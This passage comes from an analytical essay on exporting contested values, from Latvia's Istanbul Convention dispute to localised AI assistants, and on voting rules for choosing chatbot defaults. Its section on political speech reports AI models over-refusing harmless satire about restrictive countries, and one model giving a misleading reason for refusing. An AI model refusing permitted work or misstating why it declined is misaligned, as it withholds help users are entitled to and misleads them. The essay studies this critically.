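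### Latvia's unfinished withdrawal

When Latvia ratified the convention in November 2023, it declared that the term "gender" did not oblige it to change its understanding of men and women. Croatia had made a similar declaration in 2018, the year of the Bulgarian ruling. Such declarations interpret a treaty without excluding any part of it, so countries could make them even where the convention did not allow reservations. In Latvia, the dispute resumed less than two years after ratification.

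In autumn 2025, the opposition party Latvia First proposed that Latvia withdraw from the Istanbul Convention, according to LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster. The Union of Greens and Farmers, a party in the governing coalition, voted with the opposition. Parliament voted 56 to 32 to withdraw, with two abstentions, according to Saudi Gazette's *Latvia's president asks parliament to rethink Istanbul Convention exit* (2025). Supporters of withdrawal complained of "radical feminism based on the ideology of gender".

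President Edgars Rinkēvičs sent back the law withdrawing Latvia from the Istanbul Convention, arguing that the country should first pass its own law against the violence the convention covers. On 5 November 2025 the Saeima, Latvia's parliament, returned the bill to a committee and set 1 November 2026 as the deadline for proposals (Saeima, *Draft law on Latvia’s withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention returned*, 2025). That deadline fell after the next election. About 10,000 people protested in Riga on the evening of 6 November. Litvina (2026), in *Ko nākamā Saeima darīs ar Stambulas konvenciju?*, calls it the country's largest protest in many years. More than 60,000 people also signed an appeal to the president.

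The election in October 2026 did not settle the dispute. Daily Baltic's *Latvia’s next parliament to revisit Istanbul Convention dispute* (2026) quotes a politician from United List, which won, as saying that divisive questions could wait. The National Alliance told reporters that it supported the convention's measures against violence but could not accept its definition of "gender". That is close to a conditional refusal, except that no single country can meet the condition, because all the parties to the convention share the definition.

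Prime Minister Andris Kulbergs suggested a consultative referendum, according to Via Baltica's *Latvia* (2026). Edgars Pastars, a constitutional lawyer, replied that this would require changing the constitution and noted that the new parliament could leave the bill off its agenda, according to Daily Baltic's *Next Saeima may shelve convention debate, but referendum needs constitutional change* (2026). United List and the National Alliance signed a coalition agreement on 17 November. The priorities listed in Daily Baltic's *Kulbergs coalition plans ministry reforms and a development fund* (2026) include family values, the economy and defence, but not the convention. By late November the withdrawal bill had been neither passed nor dropped, so Latvia was still a member.

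### Insisting on the value, and being able to refuse

Two conditions explain most of these outcomes. An export failed over a disputed value when the exporter required anyone joining to accept that value and a local authority that objected had the power to keep the export out. When either condition was missing, the rest of the export usually survived.

| Case | Did the exporter insist on the value? | Could local objectors shut the export out? | Result |
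|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism in China, 1715–1724 | Yes | Yes | Ban on Christianity |
| Catholicism in China, 1860–1939 | Yes | No, because of the treaties | Growth to about three million |
| Soviet rule in Uzbekistan | At first, especially for party members | No | Slower campaign, continued rule |
| Universal Declaration, Saudi Arabia | No binding duty | Only by withholding its own vote | Abstention |
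| CEDAW, Saudi Arabia | No | Yes | Joined with a broad reservation |
| CEDAW, Iran | No | Yes | Stayed out |
| Istanbul Convention, Bulgaria | Yes | Yes | Did not ratify |
| Istanbul Convention, Turkey | Yes | Yes | Joined in 2012, left in 2021 |
| Istanbul Convention, Latvia | Yes | Yes | Still a member |

China offers the best support and comes closest to an experiment of any case in the table, because the two conditions changed at different times. Catholicism grew while Rome was vague about the rites, lost its legal standing after Rome insisted on banning them, and grew again once China could no longer expel it. Other things also changed over those two centuries, including the dynasty's strength and the missions' funding.

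Saudi Arabia joined CEDAW with a reservation for Islamic law. Iran's Guardian Council refused to join, even though the treaty's members would have accepted a similar reservation. Some objectors evidently see joining as endorsing the whole treaty, even with exceptions attached. People with protected values who would not buy a single share in a company that violates them seem to reason the same way.

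Latvia is an exception of the opposite kind. The convention's terms are strict and parliament can leave it, but a president, a large protest and an approaching election delayed the decision. Ukraine went further and ratified in 2022 despite opposition from several churches, as Gurmai notes. It was then fighting a Russian invasion and seeking to join the European Union, so it had strong reasons to show that it belonged with the convention's supporters. Strict terms and the power to refuse make a veto possible, but other stakes can outweigh the disputed value.

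Domestic politics explains the timing of these rejections better than the value does. Confucian families honoured their ancestors in 1692, when Kangxi tolerated Christianity, just as they did in 1724. Turkey's religious conservatives held their religious values long before 2021. In China the exporter's terms had become stricter, but in Turkey only the political situation had changed. Turkey is therefore weak evidence that insistence matters, even though its row in the table appears to fit.

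Each of these exports survived elsewhere after being refused. Catholicism continued to spread in the Americas while China banned it, and the Istanbul Convention gained members after both the Bulgarian ruling and the Turkish withdrawal. Opposition to the convention also spread. *The Istanbul Convention and the Bulgarian Constitutional Court (2021)* describes the ruling as the first legal result of a movement across Eastern Europe, and Turkish officials cited six European Union countries that had not ratified the convention by 2021. But Latvia, one of the six, joined two years later.

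### When local people do the adapting

The political scientist Amitav Acharya has a different explanation for why some foreign ideas survive. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), he argues that local people select the parts of a foreign idea that they can use, connect them with beliefs they already hold, and change the rest until the result feels familiar. He calls this process *norm localisation*. An idea is most likely to survive when respected local figures promote it and it strengthens an existing institution instead of threatening it.

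His examples come from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. In the 1990s its members accepted a version of European ideas about shared security, which led to a regional forum for discussing disputes. They rejected a Thai proposal to let members comment openly on one another's internal affairs, because it threatened their rule of non-interference. Both ideas had local sponsors, but sponsorship was not enough to win acceptance for one that conflicted with a norm the governments prized.

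Morocco's family law fits this pattern well. The king and his advisers defended the 2004 reform with arguments from Islamic law as well as the language of the UN. Zafarullah Khan similarly quoted the Quran in defense of the Universal Declaration. Ricci's policy fits less well because a foreigner designed it, though Chinese scholars who had converted helped him. A technology company that edits its model for one country is more like Ricci than like the Moroccan reformers.

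A reservation exempts one country from the disputed article, while norm localisation gives people there a reason to accept some version of it. Saudi Arabia's reservation let it stay in CEDAW for years while changing little at home. Morocco carried out the reform first and withdrew its reservation afterwards.

### Famous quarrels and forgotten ones

Historians write about the Chinese rites and the unveiling campaign because they led to dramatic conflicts. They seldom write about disputed values that people grumbled over and then ignored. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this kind of selection can mislead. A researcher who studies only revolutions will find some grievance behind every one, but she can't learn how often the same grievance did not lead to a revolution. The cases in this section include two successes, the Universal Declaration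 and CEDAW, but both are also famous for their disputes.

The Istanbul Convention offers a fairer count, since all 46 members of the Council of Europe faced the same text. Eight of them, about 17%, are outside it, and some of those may have reasons other than the word "gender". Of the 39 states that ever ratified it, one has left. Most members accepted the treaty even though it contained a disputed definition that nobody could opt out of. But these states are all European and share many institutions, so a worldwide treaty on the same terms would surely have lost more states.

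Buddhism, like the Jesuit mission, offended the Chinese value of filial duty. Confucian critics attacked monks for shaving their heads, leaving their parents and having no children to continue the family's offerings. Over several centuries Chinese Buddhists produced texts praising filial duty and took part in a yearly festival in which families made offerings to help their dead. Emperors still turned on them at times, most severely in 845, when the government closed thousands of monasteries and forced monks and nuns back into lay life. The monasteries' untaxed wealth was a large part of the reason for this suppression, from which Buddhism recovered.

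## Can local versions turn a veto into a trade-off?

A developer that meets a fierce objection in one country can offer a different version there instead of changing its model everywhere or leaving, much as Saudi Arabia joined CEDAW with a reservation. A user who had refused the system over the disputed value may accept a local version that meets her minimum, unless she also objects to what the system does in other countries.

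### Four ways to make a model differ

*System instructions* are text that a model reads before each conversation. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts the model itself, using examples of the answers the developer wants. An *output filter* is a separate program that checks each answer and can withhold it. A separate national model is the most expensive option.

| Method | What it can change | What it can't do |
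|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Language, tone, and which laws and customs the model considers | Supply knowledge the model lacks, or withstand every user who tries to get around them |
| Fine-tuning | Habits, such as how the model discusses religion | Guarantee that other subjects stay unaffected |
| Output filter | Whether an answer on a listed subject reaches the user | Write a better answer |
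| National model | Almost everything, including the training data | Match the leading models cheaply |

Suppose a user in Bangkok asks for a pamphlet against the king. A model given an instruction about Thai law could warn her that she risks prison, but a persistent user might still get it to help. A filter is harder to get past by arguing, but it might also block a law student's question about the same law.

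Some changes are also easier to confine to one country. A developer can apply an instruction or a filter only in Thailand, but if it trains the shared model to be cautious about kings, people in Australia get that caution too.

### OpenAI and the Emirates

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme offering governments help with data centres and a customised ChatGPT for their citizens. It promised to adapt ChatGPT to each country's language and culture, and described the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI". According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, however, the first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, where the technology group G42 and other companies planned a one-gigawatt computing cluster.

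The plans for the Emirates involved two versions of ChatGPT. The partners wanted to make the public version available throughout the country, and press reports in early 2026 described another that OpenAI was adapting with G42 for the government's own use. A ministry, like any employer, can reasonably want an assistant that follows official policy when drafting letters. But a public assistant that followed official policy would give residents the answers their rulers want them to hear.

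OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out what a local version may change. The company's "red lines" apply to every deployment. OpenAI will not let its models enable severe harms such as persecution, terrorism or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode their participation in civic life.

OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to trustworthy information that affects their safety. Localisation may change language and tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response if the law requires it to omit something, what type of information is missing, and why. It must also point out anything added.

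These further promises may not cover the Emirati government's version, because OpenAI would not offer it directly to consumers. Civil servants might therefore get answers with omissions that nobody tells them about.

### A student asks about gay rights

Consider a student who uses the public ChatGPT in a country that bans the promotion of homosexuality. OpenAI's rules seem to settle some requests easily:

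| Request | What the rules imply |
|---|---|
| The student asks what the law says and whether she is in danger | A full answer, because her safety may depend on it |
| She asks whether homosexuality is an illness | The same facts as anywhere else, perhaps in more reserved language |
| She asks for the arguments for and against same-sex marriage | Unclear, if the law forbids the arguments in favour |
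| An official asks for help identifying gay students | Refusal, because the red lines forbid persecution |

The third request is difficult because two of the rules conflict. ChatGPT may omit what the law forbids, but localisation may not change the balance of the facts. An answer that contains only the arguments against same-sex marriage is unbalanced, even with a notice that the others are missing. ChatGPT could stay balanced by giving neither side, but then the student would learn nothing. OpenAI could also say that arguments aren't facts, but then the promise of balance would hardly apply to moral questions.

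The notice could annoy the government. The student would learn from it that arguments in favour exist and that the state has kept them from her, and she might look for them. A ministry that only wants ChatGPT to obey the law could accept that, but one that wants people not to notice the censorship would keep refusing despite the local version.

### Permits, schoolwork and dialects

Most of the Emirati projects that OpenAI has announced since then have been less controversial. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company signed four agreements there on 2 November, covering government, investment and energy. In a pilot already under way, OpenAI's models help officials check food import applications against Abu Dhabi's rules. Officials can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The models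 run in data centres inside the country.

An Abu Dhabi official told the local newspaper *The National* that the partnership began early in 2026 (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). The government hopes to cut those times from days to minutes. People are unlikely to refuse an assistant over its views on food permits, so the pilot is a poor test of contested values. Another of the agreements, which runs for five years, will bring OpenAI's models to Emirati schools, businesses and government. It may be a better test, because pupils will surely ask about religion and history.

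Estonia is an easier case. In February 2026 OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students there, adapted to the local curriculum and teaching methods. Estonian schools could benefit a great deal from this, but it doesn't test whether localisation can overcome a clash of values, because OpenAI and Estonia had no evident clash.

Some governments also want their own model. Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched an Arabic chatbot in 2025 and advertised it as grounded in Islamic culture and values. In the Emirates, a university and G42's subsidiary Inception42 developed Jais 3, which *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) presents as a tool for mastering Arabic dialects. Nine days after that article appeared, Inception42 signed the five-year agreement to distribute OpenAI's models. The Emirates evidently sees its national model as a supplement to foreign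 ones. A government with its own model can also be tougher with OpenAI.

### Predicting local values and adopting them

Wedgwood and colleagues tested how much mentioning a country brings a model's answers closer to those of people there. They covered 13 combinations of language and country, including Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada. They tried three prompts. For Jordan, they told the model that the user was from Jordan, told it to answer as if it were from Jordan, or asked it to predict how a Jordanian would answer. The table shows how much each prompt reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's. A negative number means the distance grew.

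| Model | User's country | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 started at a distance of about 0.34. Asking for a prediction reduced this by about a fifth, but mentioning the user's country reduced it by only 2%, so the model can evidently predict Jordanian opinion better than it adopts it. The prompt that mentions the country is the closest to a simple local version, in which the model is told where the user lives but doesn't answer as someone else. That prompt didn't include an instruction to adapt, though, so explicit instructions to respect local views might work better.

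The models improved most on religion. They improved less on questions about trust in institutions and about democracy, where Qwen's predictions were slightly further from public opinion than its ordinary answers. For example, GPT-5.4 failed to predict how much people in China say they trust their institutions. Governments that have blocked or threatened chatbots have usually cared more about their own authority than about sexual morality, so the models adapt least well on the subjects that matter most to those governments. But a filter might be enough for a ministry that only wants a chatbot to stop insulting the president, since that doesn't require the chatbot to understand public opinion.

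Predicting a country's average view more accurately could make the assistant worse for people who disagree with that view. Jordan was among the countries where predictions improved most, but a secular Jordanian might not want the majority's view of God in reply to a personal question. Meta's survey in five countries also suggested that users' country is a poor guide to which answer they prefer. A setting that lets each user choose a religious or secular tone would serve them better than a national default, if the government allows it.

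National models did no better than international ones at predicting local answers. Wedgwood and colleagues tested an earlier version of Jais on Arabic, a Yandex model on Russian and a model called Airavata on Hindi. Jais's predictions for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco were on average 0.022 further from public opinion than the ordinary English answers used as a baseline. All four international models improved, by 0.036 to 0.121. Airavata improved by 0.031 on India, about as much as Claude but far less than GPT-5.4 or Gemini. The national models were small, so the comparison partly reflects size. A government may also want its model to express official values, which a survey of the public doesn't measure.

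A local version may also behave differently from one task to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no particular task or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models judged which of two countries had the more interesting culture. Changing the task produced a reliably different pattern of choices in 37% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to these changes.

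In a second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues estimated how much of one outcome a model would exchange for another, such as lives saved in different regions. Changing the task typically altered this rate by a factor of about 2.5. A model that treated one outcome as worth ten of another in a news article might treat it as worth 25, or only four, in a school essay. Broad priorities stayed much the same across tasks. The researchers varied the task, not the user's country, so they did not test localisation directly. But their results suggest that a developer who checks a local version only in ordinary chat could miss an offensive answer in a school essay.

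### When restrictions reach Brisbane

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports the models' refusals to criticise Thailand's king described at the start of the first section. The study tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It covered five places that enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive countries' laws applied.

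Two of their seven requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones. The companies' models differed greatly:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
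| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude declined to make a flyer against Turkey's president, saying it didn't make flyers against any political figure "regardless of country", but it made all five that the researchers requested against Donald Trump.

In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor concludes that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive governments and so limit everyone's speech. The results fit this only roughly, because the models don't simply apply each country's law. Turkey prosecutes people who insult its president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick made every flyer against him that the researchers requested. Taiwan has free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the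 other permissive places.

The Board can't tell what caused the differences. The models may have learned associations from their training data, in which Thailand's king often appears alongside warnings about prison. Developers may also have trained their models to be cautious about users' safety. When models advised against joining protests, they mentioned risk 57% of the time for the restrictive places and 12% for the permissive ones. This caution would make sense for a user in Bangkok but hardly for one in Brisbane. The study doesn't show that any company gave in to a government. GPT-5.2 and Grok also show that a model doesn't have to treat the two groups of places differently.

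Government influence can also reach a model through the language of its training data. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes research published in *Nature* in which ChatGPT, asked in English, answered that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese answered that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Still, a developer that has agreed to no concession could offer a Chinese-language version that contains official views.

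Local versions can help contain restrictions as well as spread them. The Oversight Board notes that social media companies have sometimes hidden material in one country while leaving it available elsewhere, which it considers less harmful than removing it for everyone. A developer could similarly apply a Thai restriction through a filter that operates only in Thailand. But companies may find it cheaper to train one model that avoids whatever any large government dislikes. Businesses that build on such a model could struggle to override its refusals, even if they sell nothing in Thailand.

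### Objections to the concession itself

A concession to one country can provoke a refusal in another, even if it changes nothing for users there. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. More than a thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and members of Congress questioned Google's chief executive. The next year Google told a Senate committee that it had ended the project. American users would never have had to use Dragonfly, but its opponents objected to Google building it at all.

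OpenAI has invited similar objections by promising "democratic AI". If its Emirati version flattered the ruling families, critics could use that slogan against the company, and some employees might think it had traded a principle for investment. The February rules make the deal easier to defend, because OpenAI can point to things it won't do for any government.

Disclosure may also help with American regulators. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission asked in July for comments on a proposed policy about companies that "surreptitiously" train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert considers the Commission's premise speculative. A secret concession to a foreign government might fit that description if it altered answers for Americans. A company would have a better defence if it confined the change to one country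 and told users about it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what a government gains from a national version. A student who dislikes the official assistant can ask a model on her own computer, with no company or ministry filtering the answer. Few people will take the trouble, so this matters most to a government that wants to keep information from determined dissidents. Open weights also weaken the developer's bargaining position. A ministry that dislikes OpenAI's disclosure rule can adapt an open-weight model itself, without promising to show its citizens any notices.

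### What people hear at home, and what the system does anywhere

Localisation works best when people object to what an assistant says in their own country. Thailand blocked YouTube in 2007 over videos that mocked its king, and lifted the block within months after YouTube agreed to hide such videos from viewers in Thailand. The videos could stay up elsewhere, even though Thai law also covers insults to the king made abroad. Pakistan's long block of YouTube ended in a similar way. A developer could likewise limit what an assistant says about a ruler or a religion in one country, and adapting its language, tone or lessons to local schools is easier still.

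Even then, the concession may satisfy the government that demanded it but not the users. A gay man in the Emirates could find the official version insulting and stop using it. If the ordinary ChatGPT is still available, he can keep using that.

A local version can't satisfy people who object to what the company does elsewhere. An American who left ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal would not return because her state got its own version, and a believer who thinks nobody should mock Muhammad may feel complicit in paying a company whose model mocks him in Denmark. Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop its limits altogether, so removing them from a version for some other country would hardly have satisfied him.

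Harm can cross borders too. If Grok refuses to undress people in photographs for users in Indonesia but does so for users in Germany, an Indonesian woman is still at risk, because a German user can upload her picture. Similarly, a government that fears its exiles may care more about a flyer made in Brisbane than one made in its own capital, where the police can deal with the author.

Developers often can't tell from an angry statement which kind of objection they face. They can ask the official whether he wants to keep the pamphlet from people in his country or to stop anyone anywhere from making it. If he wants to stop everyone, a local version will not end his refusal.

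## How could a rule for choosing defaults take vetoes into account?

Local versions need defaults too, and people within one country disagree about what they should be. Suppose a developer asks 100 people to judge four replies to a user who wants a joke about a prophet. Answer A politely declines and offers a joke about something else. Answer B jokes about forgetful clergymen. Answer C lectures the user on respect for religion, and Answer D mocks the prophet.

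The developer could choose the answer with the highest average rating. If 80 people give Answer D 9 out of 10 and the other 20 give it 0, its average of 7.2 would beat an answer that all 100 people rate at 7, even though a fifth of them find Answer D intolerable. Developers already do something similar when they train models on people's comparisons of answers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) note in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard method implicitly uses the Borda count, a voting rule that picks the option with the best average rank. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) point out in *Computing the proportional veto core* that the Borda count ignores how many people get their worst outcome.

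The opposite approach is to let anyone block an answer, but this can leave no answer at all. A devout participant might reject everything except a polite refusal, while a defender of free speech might reject the refusal as censorship. In OpenAI's CoVal study, only a small group judged each prompt, yet barely half of the prompts that Dong and colleagues analysed had an answer that nobody rejected. In a survey of thousands of people, there would hardly ever be such an answer.

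Majority voting always produces a winner between two answers, but it can give the minority its worst outcome. In Ianovski and Kondratev's example, 60 people rank *a* first, *b* second and *c* last, while the other 40 rank *b* first, *c* second and *a* last, so *a* wins. They argue that *a* may still be the right choice for president, because 60% of the public would oppose *b*, but that *b* is better as a meeting time, because more people would come. A chatbot's default seems more like the meeting time, since people who find it unacceptable can choose not to use the chatbot.

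### Three reasons to block an answer

Dong and colleagues look for a rule between these extremes. They ask each person to rank the answers and to say which are acceptable. Their rules produce a list of answers that society could permit, which may contain all, some or none of them. A developer would still have to pick the default from that list, perhaps by average rating.

An answer can fail because too few people accept it, because it burdens a minority disproportionately, or because a clearly better answer exists. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number of answers, and *s* is the number of people who accept a given answer. A group of *k* people tries to block that answer, and *b* is the number of answers that everyone in the group prefers to it.

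| Rule | When an answer fails | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | Too small a share of people, α, accepts it | *s* < α*n* |
| Moulin's proportional veto | Some group agrees that enough other answers are better, given the group's size | *b*/*m* > 1 − *k*/*n* |
| Disapproval veto core | The same, but everyone in the group must also reject the answer | *b*/*m* > 1 − *k*/*n* |
| Approval-weighted veto core | The same, but the group's size counts relative to the people who accept the answer | *b*/*m* > 1 − *k*/*s*, or *s* = 0 |
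| Disapproval Smith set | It loses to some other answer in direct comparisons, and no chain of comparisons makes up for this | See below |

The economist Hervé Moulin proposed the proportional veto in 1981. It lets a group remove a set of answers if the set's share of all the answers is smaller than the group's share of all the people. The group can block a particular answer if it can remove that answer together with every other answer that its members don't all prefer to it. Moulin proved that at least one answer always survives, and that giving groups any more blocking power could leave none.

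Dong and colleagues also require everyone in the group to reject the answer, so nobody can help block an answer she finds acceptable. Their approval-weighted version gives objectors more power as fewer people accept the answer. If more people reject an answer than accept it, *k*/*s* is above 1 and the answer always fails.

For the disapproval Smith set, let N(*x*, *y*) be the number of people who accept *x* but reject *y*, plus the number who reject both but prefer *x*. A person's preference between two answers she accepts doesn't count. Answer *x* ties or beats *y* if N(*x*, *y*) ≥ N(*y*, *x*). An answer is in the set if it ties or beats every other answer, either directly or through a chain. For example, *x* is linked to *z* by a chain if *x* ties or beats *y* and *y* ties or beats *z*.

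### One hundred people and four answers

Now suppose a united minority ranks the mocking joke, Answer D, last and rejects it, while everyone else accepts it. The minority's size determines which rules block the joke. The last column assumes that all 100 people accept the polite refusal.

| People who reject Answer D | Majority approval | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Disapproval Smith set |
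|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 21 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 26 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 51 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Of the four answers, the objectors prefer three to the joke, so *b*/*m* is 0.75. Under the disapproval veto core, they can block the joke when 0.75 is greater than 1 − *k*/100, so it takes more than 25 of them. Under the approval-weighted veto core, *k*/(100 − *k*) must be greater than 0.25, so more than 20 are enough. With 21 objectors, for example, 79 people accept the joke, and 21/79 is about 0.27.

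Under the disapproval Smith set, a single objector can rule out an answer. One person accepts the refusal but rejects the joke, and nobody does the reverse, so the joke loses. It would lose even if the other 99 people liked it best. This rule is almost as strict as giving everyone a veto, but it always leaves at least one answer.

Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, warn that protecting minorities as strongly as the full proportional veto does can greatly reduce overall welfare, and they propose a scale of weaker protections. For a chatbot, the loss depends on how much people would miss the blocked answer. Ninety-nine people who get a polite refusal instead of a joke lose little, but they could lose much more if the blocked answer were medical advice.

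Under both veto cores, the objectors also have to agree about which answers are worse than the one they reject. Suppose 30 people reject the joke, but 15 of them rank the lecture on respect even lower and reject that too. The 30 then agree on only two better answers, so neither veto core blocks the joke.

Under the disapproval veto core, an answer can become allowed because more people reject it. Suppose 26 of 100 people rank the joke last and reject it, which is enough to block it. Then add five people who also reject the joke but rank the lecture last. The joke is allowed again, because the original 26 are now 24.8% of the total, which is too few to block it, and the newcomers don't share their ranking. Dong and colleagues prove that this can't happen under the approval-weighted veto core, which counts the 26 objectors relative to the 74 people who accept the joke. That is a strong practical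 reason to prefer it, since new objections shouldn't cancel old ones when a developer surveys more people.

The veto cores sometimes give poor results. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three people and four options. Each of the first three options is acceptable to two people, but the other person ranks it last. Nobody accepts the fourth option, but nobody ranks it last either. Moulin's rule removes the first three options and keeps the fourth. The disapproval veto core does the same, while the approval-weighted veto core keeps nothing, which leaves a developer without a default.

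### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared the rules on CoVal, on simulated votes, and on surveys about nine political elections. They also built 60 cases from a survey of 301 people about who should receive a donated kidney, and 60 from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whose lives a self-driving car should spare. In the table, majority approval fails if it allows an option that a minority could have blocked with less than its proportional share of the vetoes, and the disapproval veto core fails if it allows an option that fewer than half of the people accept.

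| Dataset | Cases | Majority approval left a minority under-protected | Disapproval veto core allowed an option without majority acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated votes | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

They also tested a form of averaging, which allows an option if its average score is at least as high as the average of people's minimum acceptable scores. It left a minority under-protected on only 12 CoVal prompts, but in 27 of the 60 kidney cases.

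The approval-weighted veto core had neither kind of failure in any dataset, which was guaranteed because Dong and colleagues designed it to meet both standards. The tests therefore show how often simpler rules violate these standards, but not whether people would be happier with the approval-weighted version. The rule also doesn't avoid every objection. On 132 CoVal prompts, it allowed an answer that somebody had rejected even though another answer had no rejections.

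The data are imperfect too. Marking CoVal answers as unacceptable was optional, but Dong and colleagues treated every unmarked answer as accepted, which probably overstates acceptance. In the election surveys, many voters ranked only their favourites. The disapproval veto core depends on which options people like least, so it may have done worse there than it would with full rankings.

The Moral Machine cases look the most relevant to a global default, because each of the 137 voters is a country. In all 60 cases, at least one policy was acceptable to every country. This is limited evidence that a universally acceptable default exists, because no country's residents said what they would accept. They only chose between pairs of outcomes in imaginary accidents. Dong and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight each country gives to 24 moral features, and then used the weights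 to score 100 randomly generated policies.

They constructed the approvals in two ways. In half of the cases, each country "accepted" its highest-scoring 20%, 30% or 40% of the policies. In the rest, it accepted any policy that agreed with it on more than half of the dilemmas it had a strong opinion about. A country could therefore accept a policy that violated something its people hold sacred, as long as the policy agreed with them often enough on other dilemmas. Representing each country by one set of weights also hides disagreement among its people. The result suggests countries' average choices in these dilemmas are fairly similar, but it can't show that nobody would veto the winning policy.

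### One default or several

A developer could avoid some of these conflicts by offering several defaults and letting each user choose. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how well existing models cover what people want. They recruited 1,789 American adults and got usable answers from 1,649. Participants chose between two replies in each of ten scenarios where safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity conflicted with one another. In one, a user with few savings wants help resigning after a bad day. The assistant can either discuss the decision first, which the researchers count as helpfulness, or write the resignation letter, which respects the user's autonomy.

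Participants answered each question twice, with the options reversed the second time, and only consistent choices counted. Safety was the top value for 33% of them, honesty for 23%, autonomy for 19%, helpfulness for 18% and equity for 8%. The researchers put the same scenarios to 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. None of the models put autonomy or helpfulness first, although 37% of the participants did. Competition had not closed this gap, and autonomy lost weight in five of six model families between the oldest and newest versions tested.

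The trilemma is that a developer with a limited number of defaults may be unable to give each user the best available match and also serve all groups equally well. The proof is simple because the theorem applies only when every set of defaults within that limit leaves a large enough gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. The developer could narrow the gap by giving well-served users a worse match, but that would help nobody. Whether the trilemma matters in practice depends on the size of the gap.

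To measure it, Mitic and colleagues calculate each person's *regret*. They score a model for each person by multiplying the weight she gives each value by the weight the model gives it, then adding up the results. Her regret is how far that score falls below the score of a model that always puts her top value first. For example, suppose a woman gives autonomy a weight of 0.4, honesty 0.3 and the other three values 0.1 each. A model that weights all five equally scores 0.2 for her, and one that always puts autonomy first scores 0.4, so her regret with the equal-weight model is 0.2.

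| Defaults on offer | Lowest average regret | Worst-served group's regret with those defaults | Lowest regret achievable for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.272 | 0.272 |
| 2 | 0.074 | 0.247 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.215 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| The 23 existing models | 0.140 | 0.201 | n/a |

With three defaults, the set with the lowest average regret has one each for safety, honesty and autonomy, and it leaves people who put equity first with a regret of 0.215. Replacing the safety default with one for equity raises average regret slightly but more than halves the regret of the worst-off group. With four defaults, a single set minimises both average regret and the worst-off group's regret.

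These calculations treat a default that always favours a single value as ideal, but few people would want such a default in practice. The researchers therefore also measured the distance between a person's mix of values and the nearest model's. On this measure, the single-value defaults did far worse than the existing models, but three well-chosen mixed defaults did slightly better than all 23 (a distance of 0.217 against 0.226). Under both measures, a few distinct defaults can serve people about as well as many similar ones, or better.

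However, the study's regret scores don't measure whether people would reject an answer. Participants couldn't call an answer unacceptable, and someone with a regret of 0.2 may be content. The participants were all American, and the scenarios avoided blasphemy, homosexuality and insults to rulers. Offering several defaults also has the same limit as offering local versions. Devout users could choose a setting that declines jokes about the prophet, but that wouldn't satisfy people who object to the assistant telling such jokes to anyone.

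### Rewards for exaggeration

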